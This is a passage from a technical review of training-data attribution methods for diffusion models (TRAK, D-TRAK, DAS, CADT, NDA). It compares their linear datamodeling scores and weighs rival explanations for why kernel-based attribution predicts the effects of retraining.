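The training gradients don't allow the same freedom. The training loss fixes how much each timestep counts, and an image with a longer gradient moves the parameters further. Diffusion-ReTrac discards that information by dividing each training gradient by its length, so its training gradients no longer match the training loss. The division also leaves some randomness, because the gradient's direction still depends on a single sampled timestep.

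Lin and colleagues also propose a normalisation for DAS, because gradients and residuals "may exhibit varying magnitudes across different timesteps". Their formula for the gradient is

ḡ(x) = (1/T) Σ_t g_t(x) / √(Σ_j g_j(x)²),

and the one for the residual has the same form. They tested it on CIFAR-2 with both DAS and D-TRAK. Each cell gives the LDS in per cent without and then with normalisation.

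| Method | Images | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | Held-out | 24.78 → 26.11 | 30.81 → 31.50 | 32.37 → 32.51 |
| D-TRAK | Generated | 16.20 → 17.09 | 22.62 → 22.92 | 23.94 → 24.10 |
| DAS | Held-out | 33.04 → 33.77 | 42.02 → 42.26 | 43.13 → 43.28 |
| DAS | Generated | 20.01 → 21.24 | 29.58 → 29.60 | 30.58 → 30.87 |

All twelve scores rise, but only five rise by more than half a point, and four of those five are computed with ten timesteps. Lin and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their main comparisons, so DAS's lead over D-TRAK does not depend on it.

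The gains may be small because the denominator in the formula sums over all timesteps, so it is the same for every t. A timestep whose gradient is ten times as long as another's still counts ten times as much after the division. The square could mean the squared length, in which case the formula rescales each image's average gradient as a whole, or it could apply to each entry separately, but either way the scaling is the same at every timestep. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the ablation doesn't test whether timesteps should count equally.

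*Concept-TRAK* rescales the gradient at each timestep to length 1. This greatly improved its retrieval of concepts, but that result does not show whether rescaling would help predict a loss.

### Predicting one timestep's loss from another's

On CIFAR-2 with K-FAC influence, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the loss at a noisier timestep was sometimes a much better query function for predicting changes in L_t than L_t itself, which would not be expected if the timesteps were separate problems. They varied the timestep of the query function and left the training gradients and curvature unchanged. Losses at noisier timesteps generally predicted changes at cleaner ones well, and losses between timesteps 200 and 500 seemed to work well for many targets.

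A mismatched query can predict a loss better than the matching query does if the two queries' losses rise and fall together across retrained networks and the influence formula is more accurate for the mismatched query's loss. Suppose that L_50 and L_400 have a correlation of 0.9, and that the formula predicts L_400 with a correlation of 0.5 but L_50 with a correlation of 0.2. If the errors are otherwise unrelated, the scores for L_400 will predict L_50 with a correlation of about 0.45, more than twice that of the matching scores.

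The formula seems less accurate at clean timesteps. It failed to predict that losses rise when half the data is removed, and this failure was worst at clean timesteps and seemed to fade by timestep 500.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a smaller change to the data, keeping every training image but halving the weight of a random half. An influence function is a linear approximation, so it should be more accurate for a smaller change. But the matching query failed completely for timesteps up to 200. Losses at noisier timesteps still gave the stronger correlations, but with the opposite sign, so ranking networks by these scores would roughly reverse their order.

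Halving the weights changes the networks less than removing the images does, so random variation between training runs could explain a correlation near zero, but it doesn't readily explain a reversed sign. The true losses at different timesteps were also negatively correlated across these retrained networks, which suggests that data that helps at one noise level hurts at another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer no explanation. The result limits what one can conclude from the first experiment, because a noisier timestep is a good substitute only when the losses are positively correlated, and whether they are seems to depend on how much the data changes.

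### Trajectories of internal responses

CADT, a more recent method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the timesteps separate until the final comparison. It compares the network's internal activations rather than parameter gradients. To attribute the colour of a red triangle, for example, it runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with "red" in the condition and once with a reference colour, and subtracts the activations. It repeats this along the denoising process and uses the differences to record how strong the response is at each timestep and in which direction it changes from one timestep to the next.

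It does the same for every training image and compares the two records with a formula like TRAK's,

h(q)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹h(x_i),

where h(q) and h(x_i) are the records for the generated picture and a training image, and the rows of Z are the records of the whole training set. CADT applies the formula to small blocks of the record and adds up the results.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-100 with only coarse labels, then measured the share of the five highest-ranked images that belonged to the same intermediate category as the generated image. CADT scored 50.6%, D-TRAK 45.3% and TRAK 41.4%. With response strength alone, CADT scored 13.7%, and adding the direction of change raised this to 31.6%, so the order of the timesteps carries useful information.

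The kernel matrix is less clearly useful here. In a test with deliberately mislabelled animals, plain cosine similarity between the records found the right sources among the top five 73.4% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the kernel matrix.

The responses that best separated relevant from irrelevant training images came from timesteps 300 to 100, for both shape and colour. Georgiev and colleagues had found that the horse took form earlier in denoising, between steps 650 and 500. The two results come from different models, but both could hold for a single model. A network may represent a shape most distinctly after the shape is settled, so the best timesteps for recognising a feature may come later than those at which it forms.

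Zhang and colleagues also found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs in which both photographs had nearly the same *Concept-TRAK* score for a generated butterfly, then split each score into contributions from every combination of query timestep and training timestep. In the example they show, the two photographs' similar totals came from different timesteps. Across the 12 pairs, the model's internal responses to the two photographs differed by a median of 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph under different noise.

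Most of these tests check whether the retrieved images share a feature with the generated picture, which does not establish that they caused it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing an image's record from the comparison is not the same as retraining without the image. They did run one retraining experiment, though it did not use CADT's scores. They removed all the images of one style from a two-style ArtBench set and compared the result with removing the same number of images at random. The denoising error rose more for pictures in the missing style than for those in the other style, and the size of this difference varied with the timestep.

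## What the results imply about why kernel attribution works

The official explanation of TRAK is that each score approximates what retraining would do. It rests on four premises.

- **Linearisation.** Near the trained parameters, the output function f changes almost linearly with the parameters. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this holds fairly well for networks with far more parameters than training examples.
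- **Projection.** Random projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and the training of the linearised model depends on nothing else.
- **Newton step.** In the resulting logistic regression, one Newton step lands close to the parameters that training without example i would have given.
- **Additivity.** Removing many examples has about the same effect as the sum of removing each one.

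If all four hold, the scores have to predict the target. The reverse doesn't follow, because scores could predict the target for some other reason.

D-TRAK breaks this chain at the Newton step. A Newton step needs the gradient and curvature of the training loss, and the square function provides neither. Even if the square function were perfectly linear in the parameters, D-TRAK's scores would not describe the retraining of a network trained on the simple loss. Their success shows that scores can reach a high LDS without approximating a Newton step. The Newton step may still be accurate where it applies, and it works very well in logistic regression.

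TRAK's lower LDS than D-TRAK with the simple loss is a separate problem for the official explanation. All the functions match in that case, so TRAK should be hard to beat if the premises hold. Linearisation is the most likely cause, since a linearised loss has no minimum. The comparison gives no reason to doubt projection, because both methods project to the same number of dimensions and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee holds for any set of vectors. It mildly supports additivity, because D-TRAK also predicts by adding up scores. It implies very little about classifiers, since the margin is a matched function.

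When Park and colleagues increased the projection dimension, TRAK's LDS first rose and then fell, and it peaked at a higher dimension when they averaged over more models. Extra dimensions could not hurt if projection did nothing but lose information from the gradients. Park and colleagues suggest that projecting to fewer dimensions also regularises the scores, which is plausible but is not part of the derivation.

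### Rival explanations

One alternative is that the score measures similarity. Define new features by

ψ(z) = (ΦᵀΦ)^(−1/2) φ(z).

Without the loss weight, the TRAK score is the inner product ψ(z)ᵀψ(z_i). The features in ψ are uncorrelated over the training set, and each has the same sum of squares. Suppose 100 training images have gradient features (±10, ±1), with 25 images for each combination of signs, and the query has gradient features (10, 1).

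| Training image | Plain inner product | After decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 101 | 0.02 |
| (10, −1) | 99 | 0 |
| (−10, 1) | −99 | 0 |
| (−10, −1) | −101 | −0.02 |

The plain product depends almost entirely on the first feature, while the decorrelated product weights both features equally. Decorrelation also divides credit among duplicates. If ten identical images are the only ones with a given feature, each gets a tenth of the score that a single one would get. This makes sense because removing one of ten copies changes little.

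If the scores are similarities, many feature functions should work about equally well, provided their gradients describe the images in enough detail. This fits the CIFAR-2 results, where the square function, the average and the 1-norm scored about the same, and the maximum norm, whose gradient is much less detailed, did worse. The loss weight should also be unnecessary, but removing it from TRAK for classifiers cut the LDS by about a fifth, so similarity can't be the whole explanation for classifiers.

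Another of Park and colleagues' findings fits the similarity account. Each model in their ensemble trains on a random half of the data, so only examples in that half can be left out. Yet the scores were marginally better when they used every model to score every example, including examples the model had never trained on. This is only weak evidence for the similarity account, because the influence formula can also describe the effect of adding an example.

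A second possibility is that the score only has to separate a few strongly influential examples from the rest. Whether this is enough for a high LDS depends on how much stronger they are. When the subsets are random halves of the data, each example contributes to the variation between them in proportion to its squared influence. Suppose that 10 examples have an influence of 10 and 4,990 have an influence of 0.1. A method that scores the 10 correctly and gives the rest zero would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true effects. If the 10 had an influence of only 1, the correlation would be 0.41.

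Park and colleagues report some evidence for such sparsity. Setting small scores to zero raised the LDS on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where they kept only 1,000 nonzero scores per test image. It did not help on the two-class tasks, CIFAR-2 and QNLI. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel weights, even among the training examples with nonzero datamodel weights. Two methods can evidently both predict the results of retraining while ranking individual examples quite differently, though noise in both sets of scores would also lower this correlation.

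The remaining possibility is that errors cancel. The square function is the wrong function, but it may partly correct a poor curvature estimate. If so, fixing only one of the errors should make the scores worse. This is consistent with the query-only swap with K-FAC influence, where the training gradients and curvature were matched and the square function did very badly. But the similarity account predicts the same failure, because an inner product between two different kinds of feature doesn't measure similarity. Cancellation is also too flexible an explanation. Without a reason why the errors should offset each other, it is consistent with D-TRAK having a large advantage on CIFAR-2 and almost none on ArtBench-2, but it would also have been consistent with the opposite.

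### What the kernel matrix contributes

Zheng and colleagues' results for held-out CIFAR-2 photographs with 100 timesteps come closest to isolating the effect of the kernel matrix. Plain inner products of simple-loss gradients had an LDS of 5.07%. Adding the kernel matrix, which gives TRAK, raised this by 18.5 points, and changing the output function, which gives D-TRAK, added another 10. Dividing the plain inner products by the lengths of the gradients gave 4.89%, so the improvement doesn't come from correcting for overall gradient size.

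The contributions of the kernel matrix and the output function vary between settings. With ten timesteps, the kernel matrix adds about 6 points and the function about 15. On ArtBench-2 with 100 timesteps, plain products reach 16.00%, the kernel matrix adds 11 points, and the function adds 5.

These results show that the kernel matrix accounts for much of the method's performance, but they don't show why. Multiplying by its inverse can be interpreted as a Newton step or as decorrelation, and the algebra is the same either way. The comparison also omits a plain inner product of square-function gradients, which would show whether the better output function helps without the kernel matrix.

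Damping further complicates the comparison. When λI is added to the kernel matrix, a tiny λ gives nearly full decorrelation. A very large λ gives nearly the plain inner product, up to scale, because the inverse is then close to a multiple of the identity. Zheng and colleagues tuned λ, and therefore the degree of decorrelation, for TRAK and D-TRAK, but the plain inner product had nothing to tune. On the similarity account, partial decorrelation makes sense because directions in which few gradients point contain mostly noise.

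### A theory of TRAK's errors

Tong and colleagues provide the best theoretical support for the idea that separation is enough. They assume that the labels come from a model of the same form as the one being trained, with true parameters β*, and that the loss is the corresponding negative log-likelihood. They then compare two extreme cases, one where the query is training example i itself and one where it is independent of the training set. With n examples, d parameters and k projected dimensions, the orders of magnitude are as follows, ignoring logarithmic and similarly small factors.

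| Quantity | Query is example i | Query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Linearisation error | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Newton-step error | ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (‖β*‖²/n) · (k/d) | (‖β*‖/n) · √(k/d) |

An example's influence on itself is larger than its influence on an unrelated query by a factor of about ‖β*‖. Linearisation leaves this gap in place, even though its error is large enough to upset the exact ranking. Projection reduces the gap to ‖β*‖√(k/d). For the gap to survive, this has to be much larger than 1, so the condition is

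k ≫ d/‖β*‖².

With a million parameters, k has to be much larger than 100 if ‖β*‖ = 100, and much larger than 10,000 if ‖β*‖ = 10. A user can't directly check whether k is large enough, because nobody knows the true parameters of a real task.

A simulation with three classes and 200 parameters shows the effect. The table compares the 5th-percentile value for queries that are training examples with the 95th-percentile value for independent queries.

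| Influence or score | Training example, low | Independent, high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearised | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflates the values in both columns by 60 to 80%, but this does little harm to the ranking. At k = 50, the two groups begin to overlap.

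An image that resembles the query falls between the two extremes. Tong and colleagues show that if its correlation with the query is α, its influence is multiplied by about α. It therefore stands out from unrelated examples only if α is larger than about 1/‖β*‖.

Separation in this sense does not guarantee a high LDS. There are about n unrelated examples, and if their influences are typically close to ‖β*‖/n, the squares of those influences add up to ‖β*‖²/n. The square of one strong influence is ‖β*‖⁴/n², which is smaller because the theory requires ‖β*‖² to be well below n. A single strong example therefore contributes less to the differences between random halves than all the weak ones together. Separation can explain a high LDS only if each query has many related examples or the weak influences are far below the bound.

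The main theorems also require fewer parameters than training examples, and Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of the opposite case. The CIFAR-2 diffusion model falls in that opposite case, with 35.7 million parameters and 5,000 training images. If the condition were applied anyway with k = 32,768, ‖β*‖² would have to be much larger than 1,090 but well below 5,000, which is a narrow range. The theory also uses a single output function and requires the training loss to depend on the parameters through that function. It can explain why TRAK tolerates large errors in its approximations, but it doesn't cover the mismatched functions in D-TRAK.

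### Attribution without the network

If TRAK-style scores are similarities, a good measure of similarity should predict the effects of retraining without using the network's gradients. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, published in October 2025, comes close to testing this. Its method, NDA, starts from the exact formula for the ideal denoiser on a finite training set. This denoiser moves a noisy image towards a weighted average of the training images, with the closest images weighted most. A network that followed this formula would only reproduce its training set, so the paper uses a version by Kamb and Ganguli (2024) in which the denoiser works on small patches.

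For a patch x of the noised picture and a training patch u, the weight is

exp(−‖x − √ᾱ_t · u‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))),

divided by the sum of the same expression over all training patches. A training image's score adds up the weights of its 100 closest patches for every position in the picture. NDA then averages over five timesteps from 100 to 500 and mixes in the same calculation at half the resolution.

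When the gradient methods D-TRAK and TRAK used only ten timesteps, their LDS on held-out CIFAR-2 photographs was 26.79% and 11.42%, against 24.88% for NDA. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 14.69%, 2.93% and 11.81%. With a hundred timesteps, D-TRAK leads NDA by about nine points on both datasets, and TRAK is slightly behind NDA on CIFAR-2 and slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Comparing patches can thus match TRAK, but D-TRAK's gradients seem to contain information that the patches don't.

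The paper also tuned NDA's patch sizes, timesteps and other settings for LDS on the held-out photographs. With the same settings, NDA still reached 15.91% on generated images for CIFAR-2, compared with 18.82% for D-TRAK with ten timesteps, so tuning doesn't explain most of NDA's success.

Defenders of the official account can reply that ordinary similarity does poorly. On held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, cosine similarity scored only 7.87% on raw pixels and less than a percentage point more in CLIP's vector space. Removal tests outside diffusion models also support this reply. In Park and colleagues' experiment on facts, removing the abstracts that best matched the question's wording cut the language model's accuracy by only 10%, far less than removing the abstracts TRAK selected. For one picture in their CLIP experiment, the nearest neighbour in CLIP's vector space had a negative TRAK score.

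This reply rules out the claim that any sensible similarity will do, but it is weaker against the claim that decorrelated gradients are a particularly good similarity. NDA suggests that a good similarity needs to divide credit among training examples, as the kernel matrix also does. Ten identical patches each get a tenth of the weight in NDA, much as ten identical gradients do in TRAK, whereas CLIP similarity gives every copy full credit. No experiment has isolated this feature, and NDA differs from CLIP similarity in other ways, such as its use of patches. CLIP similarity also does better on some tests, including the class-removal experiment of Murata and colleagues, where it beat D-TRAK.

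The similarity and influence accounts are therefore closer than they first appear, because a similarity measure that allows for redundancy and reflects how a denoiser uses its training data is already a rough theory of influence. For diffusion models, the evidence favours interpreting D-TRAK's scores as this kind of similarity rather than as estimates of a Newton step. For classifiers, the removal tests and the effect of the loss weight give the Newton-step view more support.

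### What a high LDS can establish

The LDS is based on a randomised experiment over subsets of the training data, so a method that predicts how the target varies between subsets captures something about the causal effect of the data, however it computes its scores. This applies to both NDA and TRAK. But the LDS can't show that a method works for the reason its derivation gives.

The LDS is also insensitive to some important errors. It doesn't change when the scores are rescaled or when a constant is added to all of them. Because all the subsets have the same size, adding 5 to every score on CIFAR-2 adds 12,500 to the sum for every half of the training set, which leaves the LDS the same. But some negative scores would become positive, and a scheme that paid artists in proportion to their scores would make very different payments.

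Random halves are also unlike the removals that people usually care about. If an artist has 20 works in a large training set, a random half omits all of them about once in a million draws. A benchmark with 64 or 100 subsets will almost never include this case, so it can't test whether the sum of the 20 scores predicts what happens when all 20 are removed. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's scores still predicted well, with some loss of accuracy, on subsets containing 75% of the data, but these subsets were random too. Removing the highest-scoring examples is a more relevant test, but it tests only one end of the ranking.

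Estimated influence may differ more from the effect of an actual intervention for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

Researchers also use the LDS to design the methods they evaluate with it. Park and colleagues write that they "designed TRAK to optimize the linear datamodeling score", and they choose the threshold for small scores by LDS. Zheng and colleagues selected the square function and the damping in the same way. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the results of retraining on random halves of the data, but a function chosen for its high LDS doesn't provide independent evidence for a theory of why it scores well.

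### Retraining as a distribution

The LDS also averages over random seeds before it compares subsets. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating this randomness as a nuisance. It argues that training on a dataset draws one network from a distribution of possible networks, and that attribution should predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

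Suppose a network's loss on some picture is 1 for every seed. When a certain training image is removed, the loss becomes 0 for half of the seeds and 2 for the other half. The average is still 1, so the image has no influence by the LDS's standard, even though removing it makes the loss much less predictable. To capture such effects, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues also measure the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence barely moved the average but sharply increased the spread. Removing a different example shifted the average most.

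Another experiment tested how far retraining noise hides the effect of removing a single example. Predictions for individual runs were nearly uncorrelated with the actual results, but the averages over many seeds agreed closely.

Their main theorem weakens another objection to the official account, that influence functions assume a convex loss. The theorem concerns the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight, calculated through every step of a training run. Under certain conditions, including shrinking step sizes and fast enough convergence, this derivative approaches the influence formula at whichever local minimum the run reaches, even if the loss isn't convex. The exception is a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task about the strength of concrete, the correlation between predictions from the derivative and from the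 influence formula reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the measured output.

Zheng and colleagues concluded from D-TRAK's success that theory is an unreliable guide when the loss is not convex. The theorem suggests that non-convexity alone is not the problem. But it supports the formula with the true Hessian and the gradients of the actual training loss, so it supports matched functions but not the square function. It also applies to tiny changes in the weight of one example, while the LDS involves removing half the dataset. TRAK could fail because it approximates the formula, because removing half the dataset is too large a change, or for both reasons.

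A data-pruning experiment gives the distributional view some practical support. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that they predicted to be harmful using influence functions, then retrained an image classifier. Accuracy improved more when they averaged the predicted effects over ten seeds than when they chose a separate set of images for each seed. If influence functions mainly predicted the outcome of a particular run, the separate sets should have worked better.

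They propose replacing the average in the LDS with other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, which can be calculated from the same retrained networks with almost no extra computation. Evaluating TRAK and D-TRAK this way would show whether the square function predicts anything beyond the average loss. However, the existing D-TRAK benchmark has only three networks per subset, too few to estimate a distribution well.
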